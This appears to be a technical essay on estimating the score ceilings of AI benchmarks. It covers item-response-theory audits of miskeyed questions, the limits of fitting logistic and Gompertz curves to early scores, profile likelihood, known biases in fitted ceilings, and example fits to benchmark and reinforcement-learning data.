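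Their real example also shows that a low ceiling can have a different cause. It uses 11,154 students' answers to 12 questions about tobacco and alcohol. The question about drinking wine had an estimated slipping parameter of 0.46, with a standard error of only 0.014. Many people who drink alcohol don't drink wine, which is a preference rather than a mistake, and a single scale of alcohol and tobacco use can't represent it. An AI benchmark that mixes skills could produce the same effect if, for example, a question required image recognition and several of the strongest models were poor at it.

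### Question ceilings on AI benchmarks

AI researchers have far fewer than 5,000 test-takers, but they have many questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes an early use of d from 2021, when Rodriguez and colleagues treated it as a feasibility score for each question and used it to filter out unsolvable ones.

Zhou and colleagues also call d feasibility. They estimated it with two neural networks, one for the AI models' abilities and one for the four parameters of each question. On held-out answers, the networks predicted 80 percent of passes and failures correctly, against 72 percent for a four-parameter model fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood. When they retrained the networks on random subsets of the questions, the new d values correlated with the original ones at 0.90 to 0.94.

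This stability doesn't show whether the estimates would hold up once stronger models arrive, because the retraining changed the questions but kept the same 12 AI models. Each question also has only 12 results, one pass or failure per model. Those results can form only 4,096 different patterns, so most of the 41,871 questions must have exactly the same results as some other question. Any difference between the ceilings of two such questions comes from the fitting procedure or from the choice of answers held out for testing.

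Land and Bikel used many more AI models and had a narrower aim, to find wrong answer keys. They collected answers to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks from 114 models dating from 2023 to 2026. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. The other four contained preference questions, in which a model must pick the best of two or more responses. To avoid near-duplicates, Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's.

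They removed 137 questions on which the most common answer was tied or invalid and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer, usually the right one. (Someone calculating the benchmarks' ceilings would have to put most of these back, with a d near 1.) That left 19,164 questions, which would need nearly 80,000 parameters in a full four-parameter fit. To make this manageable, Land and Bikel fitted the model in two stages:

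1. They estimated the models' abilities from the 16,300 questions on which better models generally did better. At this stage, they fixed d at 1 and c at the rate expected from guessing, and used a single discrimination for each subset of a benchmark.
2. They held the abilities fixed and estimated a, b, c and d separately for each of the 19,164 questions.

The first stage prevents most miskeyed questions from distorting the ability scale. Its filter excluded 97 percent of the questions that later fitted better with a ceiling of 0 than with a ceiling of 1.

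The estimated ceilings clustered at the two ends of the range. In the second stage, 12,357 questions had a d above 0.999 and 151 had a d below 0.001. These counts alone place the average only between about 64 percent, if the 6,656 questions in between all had ceilings near 0, and about 99 percent, if they all had ceilings near 1. The benchmark ceiling therefore depends mostly on the intermediate values, and at least some of those are artefacts of the fitting.

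The free fit gave one miskeyed question a ceiling, d, of 0.73, which looks only slightly suspicious. When Land and Bikel started the same fit from a falling curve, it ended at a ceiling of 0. The fitting algorithm improves the parameters step by step and can stop at a local minimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but worse than one further away. The free fit had stopped at a rising curve, although a falling one fitted better.

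### Forcing the ceiling to 0 or 1

To avoid the local minima, Land and Bikel fitted each question twice more, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, leaving a, b and c free. They then subtracted the average log-likelihood of the d = 1 fit from that of the d = 0 fit. If the difference is positive, a curve that falls to zero fits the answers better than one that rises to 100 percent, which means that greater ability makes a model less likely to choose the keyed answer.

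To evaluate this measure, they needed to know which keys were wrong. Checking about 20,000 questions by hand was impractical, so they had GPT-5.4 weigh strong models' arguments for and against each key and label the key correct, wrong or a matter of taste. The table compares several ways of ranking the questions by how suspect their keys are, leaving out those labeled a matter of taste. Average precision would be 1 if a ranking put every wrong key ahead of every correct one.

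| Ranking method | Average precision | Wrong keys in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced comparison of d = 0 and d = 1 | 0.843 | 95.0% |
| Failures among the ten ablest models | 0.761 | 91.5% |
| Supervised classifier using a, b, c and d | 0.717 | 90.0% |
| Lowest d in the free fit | 0.703 | 87.0% |

The raw d is informative, since 87 percent of the 200 questions with the highest d had wrong answer keys, but it works less well than counting how many of the ten best models failed each question. This is largely because thousands of questions have almost identical d values near the ends of the range, so d cannot rank them meaningfully. The forced comparison gives a graded score instead. That score was positive for 874 questions, and GPT-5.4 had labelled 81 percent of these as miskeyed or matters of taste, compared with 3 percent of the other questions.

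GPT-5.4 is a strong model, so it may make the same mistakes as the models whose disagreement it was judging. Land and Bikel refitted everything without its answers and got almost the same ranking, but they acknowledge that this doesn't rule out errors that strong models share. When they reviewed the top questions themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 had sometimes endorsed an answer key that was a matter of taste.

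The share of the top 100 questions that had wrong keys was lower with fewer AI models. It was 98 percent with all 114 models, 97 percent with 57, 90 percent with 29, 85 percent with 15 and 71 percent with seven. Models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so 114 models provide less evidence than 114 independent test-takers would.

For a forecaster, the main limitation is that the forced comparison ranks questions but doesn't estimate their ceilings. A question with two equally good answers might have a true d of 0.5, and neither forced value describes it. An auditor can use the ranking to decide which questions to read first, but averaging its scores would not give the benchmark's ceiling.

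The share of flagged questions ranged from under 1 percent for the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 32 percent for the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench, a preference benchmark. Many of the RM-Bench errors came from a rule that paired a short "correct" response with a detailed response containing a planted error, so the short one was sometimes worse overall. Other benchmarks had inherited wrong answer keys from older ones. A forecaster therefore can't use one benchmark's ceiling for another, and errors in the ceilings of related benchmarks may not be independent.

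### A wrong key or a very hard question

According to Land and Bikel, a low d can mean that the answer key is wrong, that the best answer is debatable, or that the question is too hard even for the top models. Only the first two lower the benchmark's ceiling.

Pass rates on multiple-choice questions can distinguish a wrong answer key from a hard question. With four options, the pass rate stays near 25 percent at all abilities if the question is too hard, but falls towards 0 as ability rises if the key is wrong. Pass rates on free-response questions can't distinguish the two, since models almost never pass in either case. An auditor would have to read the answers and check whether the strong models agree on one.

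A flat pass rate provides little information about d. Suppose a sound four-option question has b = 4 and a = 1.5, and the best model has an ability of 2. That model's chance of passing is 28.6 percent, compared with 25 percent on a question that every model can only guess at. Results from about a hundred models, most of them weaker, can't reveal such a small difference. The fitting rules may then determine the result. Land and Bikel limited b to values between −2 and 2, so their fit could not give this question its true difficulty and would have to lower its ceiling or discrimination instead. Removing the upper limit made the forced comparison worse, reducing the share of wrong keys in its top 200 by about 5 percent.

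A falling pass rate doesn't prove the key is wrong either. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly before it could be included. Land and Bikel treated all its keys as correct because they couldn't check them without specialists. The forced comparison still flagged six of the 165 questions. In one, about common sources of error in genomics, the key lists two of four problems, but the strong models tended to choose an option with three. Weaker models seemed to answer such questions almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern, and Land and Bikel accept that the answers alone can't show whether the key or the stronger models are wrong.

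If all six answer keys were wrong and no strong model could match them, the ceiling for these 165 questions would be 96.4 percent. If all six were right, it would be 100 percent. Specialists could settle this by checking the six keys. Another way is to wait for better models, which should start passing questions that are merely hard but keep failing those with wrong keys.

Waiting for new models works only if they haven't learned the keys, because a pass by a model that may have learned them is poor evidence that a question is sound. On the preference benchmarks, one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78 percent of the keys that the forced comparison flagged, compared with 38 percent for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they couldn't check without access to the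 data.

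## How much a rising curve reveals about its ceiling

Most forecasters don't have question-by-question results from a hundred models. They have one score per model and perhaps ten or twenty points in a frontier series, so they have to infer the ceiling, d, from the shape of the curve. Their accuracy depends mainly on how far the scores have risen, because logistic curves with very different ceilings look almost the same until about the midpoint.

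### The early part of the rise

With a floor of zero, the logistic trend is y = dσ(k(t − t0)). If u stands for the exponential d·exp(k(t − t0)), the same trend is

1/y = 1/u + 1/d.

While the score is far below the ceiling, 1/u is much larger than 1/d, and the curve is approximately

y ≈ u − u²/d.

The leading term, u, grows at the rate k, and its height depends on the ceiling d and the midpoint t0 only through d·exp(−k·t0). At k = 2 per year, lowering the ceiling from 100 to 80 percent and moving the midpoint about six weeks earlier leaves u unchanged. The ceiling and midpoint can be estimated separately only from the second term, u²/d, which is small while u is small.

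Near a score of 10 percent, u² is about 0.01, so the second term is about 0.01 for a ceiling of 1.0 and 0.0125 for a ceiling of 0.8. The two curves therefore differ by about 0.25 percentage points, but the standard error of a 10 percent score on 200 questions is 2.1 points. The table uses the exact formula to compare the curves at other scores.

| Score with a ceiling of 100% | Score with a ceiling of 80% and the same u | Gap | Standard error, 200 questions |
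|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 0.06 points | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 9.8% | 0.24 points | 2.1 points |
| 25% | 23.5% | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 44.4% | 5.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 points | 2.8 points |

The gap becomes larger than the standard error at a score of about 40 percent. Forecasters are worse off in practice, because the table holds u fixed. A real fit also has to estimate k and t0, and adjusting them closes much of the gap.

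An exponential curve, which has no ceiling, can closely match the first half of a logistic curve. *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots the logistic function σ(x) up to its midpoint against the exponential 0.51·exp(0.69x), and the two never differ by more than 1.8 percentage points over that range.

None of this would matter if the scores were exact. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that three noise-free values determine all three parameters of a logistic curve with a floor of zero. If the three dates are equally spaced and Y1, Y2 and Y3 are the reciprocals of the scores, the ceiling follows from

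1/d = (Y1Y3 − Y2²)/(Y1 + Y3 − 2Y2).

Suppose the running example, with k = 2 and a midpoint at the start of 2026, has a true ceiling of 90 percent. The scores at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026 are then 1.6, 10.7 and 45.0 percent, and the formula correctly gives a ceiling of 90 percent. If the 2025 model happens to solve two more of the 200 questions, a difference of less than half a standard error, the formula gives 73 percent. If it solves two fewer, the formula gives 137 percent, which is impossible for a pass rate.

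The ceiling of a logistic curve is therefore identifiable in principle from early data, but not in practice.

### Scores past the midpoint

The ceiling mainly affects high scores. Changes in k and t0 matter most on the steep middle part of the curve and hardly at all near the plateau, so late scores depend almost entirely on the ceiling.

Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018), in *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability in nonlinear biological models*, studied how sensitive the data are to each parameter at different stages of growth. They used the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the expected data respond to each parameter relative to the noise. As Sandberg and colleagues summarise the result, early data on a logistic growth curve are sensitive to the growth rate but largely insensitive to the ceiling. After the inflection point, where growth starts to slow,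 the data become sensitive to the ceiling and largely insensitive to the growth rate.

In *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals in Inverse Problems*, Banks, Ernstberger and Grove (2006) reach a similar conclusion by dividing the logistic curve into three regions. Data from the nearly flat beginning can't determine the ceiling. Data from the middle, where the curve climbs and bends, can determine all the parameters. Data from the plateau determine the ceiling well but not the starting level or the growth rate.

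The same kind of calculation shows how quickly the uncertainty falls in the running example. It assumes a true ceiling of 90 percent and a new score every three months from the start of 2024, each with the independent random error of a 200-question benchmark. The last column shows the standard error for a forecaster who knows k.

| Scores up to | Last expected score | Standard error of the ceiling | Standard error if k is known |
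|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 10.7% | over 1,000 points | about 300 points |
| Start of 2026 | 45.0% | 45 points | 20 points |
| Middle of 2026 | 65.8% | 14 points | 7 points |
| Start of 2027 | 79.3% | 5 points | 3 points |
| Middle of 2027 | 85.7% | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Start of 2028 | 88.4% | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |

The ceiling can't exceed 100 percent, so a standard error of over 1,000 points means that the scores contain practically no information about it. In mid-2026, when the best model scores 66 percent, the forecaster still can't tell a ceiling of 90 percent from one of 75 or 100. The standard error doesn't fall to about 3 points until the score is within 5 points of the ceiling.

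The errors in the three parameters are also linked. With scores up to the start of 2026, the estimated ceiling has a correlation of 0.99 with the estimated midpoint and −0.90 with the estimated speed k. A fit that puts the ceiling too high will therefore usually put the midpoint too late and the speed too low, and these errors largely cancel over the dates with scores so far. With scores up to the start of 2028, the correlations weaken to 0.74 and −0.64.

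Sandberg and colleagues show the link between ceiling and midpoint by plotting the fitting error for every combination of the two. With early data, a wide range of combinations fits about equally well. As more data arrive, the combinations that fit well narrow to a long trench in the plot, along which a higher ceiling goes with a later midpoint. The trench shrinks to a single clear minimum only when the data cover enough of the curve.

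### Profile likelihood

A forecaster with a real series doesn't know the true curve and so can't calculate the table above. Profile likelihood is a way to find out how well the data at hand determine one parameter while allowing for uncertainty in the others. For the ceiling, it works as follows:

1. Fix d at a trial value, such as 60 percent.
2. Refit k and t0 with d held at that value, and note the log-likelihood of the best fit.
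3. Repeat this for trial values across the whole plausible range.
4. Plot the log-likelihood against d.

A sharp peak means that the data determine the ceiling. A flat profile means that k and t0 can compensate for almost any change in d, so the data leave the ceiling undetermined. To turn the plot into an approximate 95 percent confidence interval, the forecaster keeps every value of d whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. (The number is half of 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.)

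Simpson and Baker (2024) demonstrate the method in *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models* on a curve whose limit the data do determine. They simulated 11 noisy temperature readings over 100 minutes as an object cooled from 180°C almost to room temperature, the level the curve approaches. The profile for room temperature had a single clear peak at 25.4°C, and the 95 percent interval of 17.0 to 33.0°C contained the true value of 20°C.

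The profile for the running example looks very different. The next table shows it for the nine quarterly scores up to the start of 2026, when the best model reaches 45 percent. Each score is exactly the value expected with a ceiling of 90 percent, so the scores contain no random noise, but the log-likelihoods are calculated for a 200-question benchmark.

| Fixed ceiling | Refitted k | Refitted midpoint | Loss of log-likelihood |
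|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | June 2025 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 2.3 | August 2025 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 2.1 | November 2025 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 2.0 | January 2026 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.9 | February 2026 | 0.02 |
| None (exponential) | 1.5 | none | 1.1 |

Every ceiling from about 50 percent upwards is inside the 95 percent interval, and so is an exponential with no ceiling. The scores rule out only ceilings that the best model has nearly reached. With scores up to the start of 2027, when the best model is at 79 percent, a ceiling of 100 percent loses 1.3 units and is still inside the interval. By the middle of 2027 it loses 5.2 units and is outside the interval.

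In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2023) found the same one-sided pattern for the growth of simulated tumours. They fitted a logistic curve to 22 measurements from the first five days. The profile showed that the maximum size must exceed any size observed, but set no upper limit. According to *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function*, a parameter whose profile is flat on only one side could become identifiable with more data, while a completely flat profile points to a problem in the model's structure.

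The profile is also safer than the symmetric interval that most fitting software reports. With a standard error of 45 points, that interval would extend about two standard errors either side of 90 percent, from 2 to 178 percent. It would include a ceiling of 10 percent, although the best model has already scored 45 percent.

### Simulated fits with a known ceiling

Researchers on growth curves have tested such fits by simulation, where they know the true ceiling. The best-known rule of thumb comes from a study by Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis. As Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports, they made about 35,000 fits to simulated data with different amounts of noise and different portions of the curve visible. If the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each point was accurate to better than 10 percent, the uncertainty on the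 ceiling was below 20 percent at a confidence level of 90 percent. (When Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, restated the rule, he gave the confidence level as 95 percent and the number of fits as 40,000.)

This result is more optimistic than the 45-point standard error at the midpoint of the running example, probably because the noise levels differ. If the 10 percent is relative to each value, a score of 2 percent would need an error below 0.2 points, but its standard error on 200 questions is 1 point. A 200-question benchmark reaches a relative precision of 10 percent only once the score is above about 33 percent, so the early part of a frontier series is much noisier than the rule allows.

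Even when the rule applies, its 20 percent margin is wide for a benchmark. If the true ceiling is 90 percent, the margin covers 72 to 108 percent. That might be good enough for planning a factory, but someone forecasting pass rates usually wants to know whether the ceiling is 90 or 100 percent.

The condition that half the curve must be visible is also somewhat circular. The 2007 article describes it as half of the *fitted* curve, and the halfway point depends on the ceiling the forecaster is trying to estimate. If the fitted ceiling is too low, the data seem to cover more of the curve than they do.

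Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes a smaller simulation with a true ceiling of 1. Each data set had 16 points at random times, with random errors that had a standard deviation of 0.05. The fitting software failed to find a solution when the points stopped at or before the midpoint. The fitted ceilings in 1,000 runs ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 when the points went up to 88 percent of the true ceiling, and from 0.90 to 1.18 when they went up to 95 percent. These ranges show the extremes, so a typical error would be smaller.

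Fitting software can be more misleading when it finds a solution than when it fails to find one. Banks and colleagues fitted logistic curves to 13 noise-free points from the very beginning of a curve with a ceiling of 80, the last of them at only about 0.6 percent of the ceiling. Depending on the initial guess, the fitted ceiling was 0.4, 6.6, 53 or 126, and all four curves passed very close to the data. With 61 points from the middle region, three of the four initial guesses gave a ceiling of almost exactly 80, but the fourth gave 30. A forecaster can easily check for this problem by starting the fit from several different ceilings.

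Sandberg and colleagues used simulation to test whether knowing the growth rate helps in estimating the ceiling. They drew five noisy points from the first half of a curve with a ceiling of 1, then estimated the ceiling with a Bayesian method that initially treated all values between 0 and 2 as equally likely. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. They conclude that knowing the growth rate improves the estimate.

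The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The initial distribution has an average of 1, which is also the true ceiling, so a method that learned nothing from the data would have scored perfectly on this measure. The standard deviation of the estimates also rose from 0.14 to 0.19 when the growth rate was known. If this standard deviation measures the spread between repetitions, the typical error, combining spread and bias, was about 0.18 when the growth rate was unknown and 0.19 when it was known.

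### Ceilings that follow the latest score

Logistic curves fitted early often underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues observe that such fits tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They cite a paper from July 2020 whose logistic model predicted a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times as high, partly because of later waves that the model did not include.

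The most detailed evidence comes from marketing. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997) examined the Bass model, an S-curve for the spread of a new product whose ceiling is the number of people who will ever buy it. Earlier studies had often estimated ceilings close to the number of people who had already bought the product when the data ended. This would be a strange coincidence if the estimates were sound, because researchers stopped collecting data at many different stages of growth.

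Van Den Bulte and Lilien refitted the model to 12 innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, when the observed number of buyers rose by 10 percent, the fitted ceiling rose by about 5 percent, and the coefficient for imitation between buyers fell by about 10 percent. If a benchmark behaved the same way and the best score rose from 40 to 60 percent, a fitted ceiling of 70 percent would rise to about 86, even though the benchmark had not changed.

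A growing market could also raise the fitted ceiling, so Van den Bulte and Lilien repeated the exercise on data simulated from the Bass model with a constant true ceiling. The fitted ceiling drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing data, the fits could underestimate the ceiling by 20 percent and overestimate the imitation coefficient by 30 percent. The bias depended on the noise, the number of observations and the distance between the last observation and the true ceiling. They attribute the bias to ill-conditioning, meaning that the data contain too little information for the number of parameters.

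Modis, who has made more than 15,000 logistic fits to historical data, reports the same tendency and considers all fitting programs "generally biased toward a low ceiling". His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keep the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. Keeping the highest of several estimates is a rough correction that may be too small or too large, and it would push some benchmark ceilings above 100 percent.

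The estimated ceiling isn't always too low. The highest estimate in Cook's simulation was 70 percent too high, and one of the four early fits by Banks and colleagues was above the true value. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, a follow-up to the marketing study, finds that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction if the true adoption curve is more skewed to the right than the Bass model allows. A forecaster should therefore refit the curve to shorter versions of the series and see how the estimate has changed. If it has risen with nearly every new record score, the latest estimate will probably rise too.

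### More questions, later scores and shared parameters

With scores up to the midpoint, using 2,000 questions instead of 200 in the running example would reduce the ceiling's standard error from 45 to 14 points. But scores also scatter around the trend because developers release models of uneven quality at irregular times, and extra questions don't reduce that scatter.

Later scores improve the estimate of the ceiling far more than extra precision in the early scores does. With scores only up to the start of 2025, a benchmark 100 times as large would still leave a standard error of more than 100 points. Another year of scores on the original benchmark reduces it to 45. Cook likewise found that adding data points to the left half of the curve did not make the software converge, and recommends a few data points spread along the curve rather than many at one end. A commenter on Cook's post reports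 that the ceiling and the midpoint remained poorly determined even with 10,000 data points from the left tail.

Extra early points do not solve the problem, and Banks and colleagues argue that they can even increase the standard errors. In theory, new observations never reduce the Fisher information when errors are independent and the noise level is known, so the standard errors cannot grow. They can still grow in practice if the computer has to invert a nearly singular matrix or if the new points change the estimate of the noise.

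The third option is to use information from outside the series. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide to identifiability in biology, says that poorly identifiable models can be improved by measuring different outputs, refining the model's structure or adding prior knowledge. For benchmarks, this could mean fitting several similar ones together with a shared k. In the running example, knowing k would roughly halve the ceiling's standard error around the midpoint, from 45 to 20 points or from 14 to 7.

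The benefit depends on k being the same across benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' model gives each benchmark its own slope, so a common rate of progress in capability doesn't imply a common k. With scores up to the midpoint, a borrowed k that is 10 percent too high would lower the fitted ceiling in the running example by 15 to 20 points. A joint fit that lets k vary moderately between benchmarks would reduce this risk but gain less precision.

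Adding free parameters to the curve usually makes the estimates worse. Van Den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible models on six innovations in case the simple one was wrong, and the fitted values drifted more. Fitting a free floor to benchmark scores would have a similar effect unless the series includes AI models weak enough to determine the floor.

### The wrong kind of S-curve

All the calculations so far assume that the true trend is logistic. The estimated ceiling depends heavily on this assumption, because a logistic curve is symmetrical, so the way it bends before the midpoint determines how it levels off afterwards. If the real trend has a different shape, the forecaster can get a precise but wrong estimate of the ceiling, however much data there is.

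A common alternative to the logistic curve is the Gompertz curve, which rises fastest at about 37 percent of its ceiling and then approaches the ceiling slowly. Suppose a benchmark's scores follow the Gompertz curve exp(−exp(−x)), which has a ceiling of 100 percent. A logistic curve can pass exactly through any three equally spaced points on this curve, and the formula for three noise-free scores gives the logistic curve's ceiling.

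| Three exact scores | Ceiling of the logistic curve through them |
|---|---|
| 6.6%, 36.8%, 69.2% | 77.0% |
| 36.8%, 69.2%, 87.3% | 95.0% |
| 69.2%, 87.3%, 95.1% | 99.2% |

The first fit puts the ceiling 23 points too low, even though the scores have no error and extend well past the midpoint. The opposite mistake puts it too high. A Gompertz curve through three points of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, at scores of 26.9, 50.0 and 73.1 percent, levels off at 133 percent, which is 33 points too high. More questions wouldn't correct either error.

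Sandberg and colleagues give an even less favourable example, a family of curves that are identical up to the inflection point and then slow down at different rates. All of them reach 50 percent in the same way, but by their formula they level off at 100, 83, 75 and 67 percent. A forecaster with data only from before the inflection point could not tell them apart. Fitting a logistic curve would still give a definite ceiling, but the certainty would come from the choice of curve. The invented benchmark with 70 easy and 30 very hard tasks has the same problem, since its early scores contain almost no information about the hard tasks.

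The data often don't show which kind of curve to use. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 warning by Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known curves and found that goodness of fit was not an adequate guide to the right one. A more general curve that includes several shapes avoids the choice but is harder to fit. *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models* compares three curves on coral regrowth data. The logistic curve's parameters were identifiable, but those of the Gompertz curve and the more flexible Richards curve were not identifiable in practice.

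A forecaster can at least fit both a logistic and a Gompertz curve and compare the ceilings. Similar ceilings don't prove that either is right, but a large difference shows that the estimate depends on the assumed shape. For the first three scores in the table above, the logistic ceiling would be 77 percent and the Gompertz ceiling 100 percent.

The choice of curve matters much less once the plateau is visible. Browning and Simpson generated tumour sizes from a detailed biological model with a maximum radius of 320 micrometres and fitted simpler curves to the whole period of growth. The logistic curve gave a maximum of 316 and a bounded version of the Gompertz curve gave 317, both within about 1 percent of the true value. However, the logistic curve overestimated the growth rate, giving 1.21 per day instead of the true 1.00.

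## Ceilings fitted to AI progress data

Researchers have fitted ceilings to AI data of very uneven quality. A benchmark may have only seven record scores to fit, while a single long training run can supply about 75 measurements and continue until the curve is nearly flat. Ceilings from training runs are much more reliable, but they describe one training method rather than the benchmark. Some researchers have also fitted a ceiling to METR's time horizons, where the ceiling would be a limit on ability itself.

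### Seven to ten record scores per benchmark

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a 4PL, a four-parameter Gompertz curve and a straight line to the frontier series of five benchmarks. The paper is mainly about whether one general factor explains AI models' scores on different tests, and the fits only describe how the tests saturate. The benchmarks include MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and HumanEval, which consists of short programming problems.

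| Benchmark | Record scores | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Ceiling of the chosen curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | none (line) |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | none (line) |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood of the best fit. Lower values are better, and a difference of Δ between two curves corresponds to odds of about e^(Δ/2) to 1 in favor of the curve with the lower AIC. On MMLU, the logistic curve's AIC is 0.2 lower than the Gompertz curve's, which gives odds of 1.1 to 1, practically a tie. On HumanEval, the Gompertz curve's AIC is 1.1 lower, which gives odds of 1.7 to 1 in its favor.

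These near-ties matter because a Gompertz curve usually levels off well above a logistic curve fitted to the same rising scores. Krakauer gives the ceiling only for the selected curve. The figure of 94 percent for MMLU therefore depends on a choice of curve that the data hardly support, and slightly different record scores could have reversed that choice.

GPQA Diamond is the only benchmark where both S-curves clearly beat the straight line, with odds of about 600 to 1. But early models score near the 25 percent guessing rate, and a slow start followed by a fast rise would count against a straight line even if the scores had not begun to level off.

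The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is 104 percent, which is impossible for a pass rate. Krakauer reads it as a sign that the benchmark has not saturated. A forecaster could avoid this by limiting the ceiling, d, to 100 percent. The fitted value would then probably be exactly 100, which would mean only that no lower ceiling fit the scores better.

The MATH result suggests a problem with the fitting itself. A logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling can approximate a straight line as closely as one likes, so the best one can't fit worse than the line. Its AIC should therefore be at most 4 points higher, which is the penalty for its two extra parameters, but the fitted curve's AIC is 7.5 points higher. Either limits on the parameters or a local minimum must have kept the search from finding the best fit, and the same thing could have affected the ceilings for the other benchmarks.

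Seven scores may also be too few to support an S-curve's four parameters. For small samples, statisticians usually add 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to the AIC, where n is the number of data points and p counts the noise level as a parameter. With seven scores, this adds 60 for an S-curve and 8 for a line. After the correction, the line would have the lower AIC on all five benchmarks, by about 11 points even on GPQA Diamond. A straight line can't be the true trend for a pass rate, so it is unsuitable for forecasting, but the corrected comparison doesn't support the fitted ceilings either. Krakauer acknowledges that the small sample makes the statistical conclusions provisional.

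Other evidence can test these ceilings. On GPQA Diamond, the six answer keys that Land and Bikel's method flagged could lower the ceiling only to 96.4 percent. A ceiling of 92 percent would require about twice as many unpassable questions.

Later scores can show that a fitted ceiling is too low, but they can't confirm that it is right. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 92 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. A single score of 93 percent would be weak evidence against the fit, but one of 97 percent would be hard to reconcile with it. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a standard error of 0.2 points, so a score of 95 percent would be enough to reject its fitted ceiling of 94. HumanEval's fitted ceiling is above 100 percent, so no score could show that it is too low.

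### One training run with a visible plateau

The best evidence that a fitted ceiling can be accurate comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the kinds of answer that earn a reward more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tracked how a model's pass rate R rises with the computing time C spent on this training. They fitted the curve

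R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. If the horizontal axis is the logarithm of C, this is the 4PL with R₀ as the floor, A as the ceiling and B as the slope.

Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate every 100 training steps on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of the training data. The model attempted each problem 16 times, so each measurement averages 16,000 attempts, and random variation between attempts changes it by less than 0.4 percentage points. The choice of problems can also introduce error, but because the problems stay the same throughout, this error shifts the whole curve without making it more jagged.

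Even with such data, Khatri and colleagues found it difficult to fit A, B and C_mid all at once, so they used a grid search:

1. Take every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and 100 values of C_mid from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor).
2. For each of the 7,100 combinations, find the best B.
3. Keep the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

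This is close to the profile method, and it avoids the local minima that can trap an ordinary search. But the grid can't return a ceiling above 0.8, so an estimate of 0.8 would have been a warning that the best-fitting ceiling might be higher.

Their longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They compared the S-curve with a power law, R = A − D/C^B, which researchers often use for pretraining. The table shows the ceilings they estimated from different parts of the run.

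| Part of the run used (GPU-hours) | Ceiling, S-curve | Ceiling, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 | not given |
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | not given |

The pass rate levelled off near 0.65, so the S-curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. The power law gave the right ceiling only when Khatri and colleagues restricted the fit to late data, such as the range from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

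The two formulas are almost the same at high compute, where the S-curve is approximately A − (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B, but they differ at low compute. When C equals C_mid, the S-curve has made half its gain, while the power law with the same A and B is still at R₀. To fit the early scores, the power law needs a smaller exponent, which makes it approach its limit more slowly and raises the estimated limit. The wrong curve again gives a wrong ceiling, this time even with dozens of precise measurements.

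Khatri and colleagues also trained three models independently with the same method and settings, and the fitted ceilings differed by at most ±0.015. They suggest 0.02 as a reasonable margin of error. That would be excellent for a benchmark forecaster. In the running example, the ceiling fitted to scores up to the midpoint had a standard error of 45 points.

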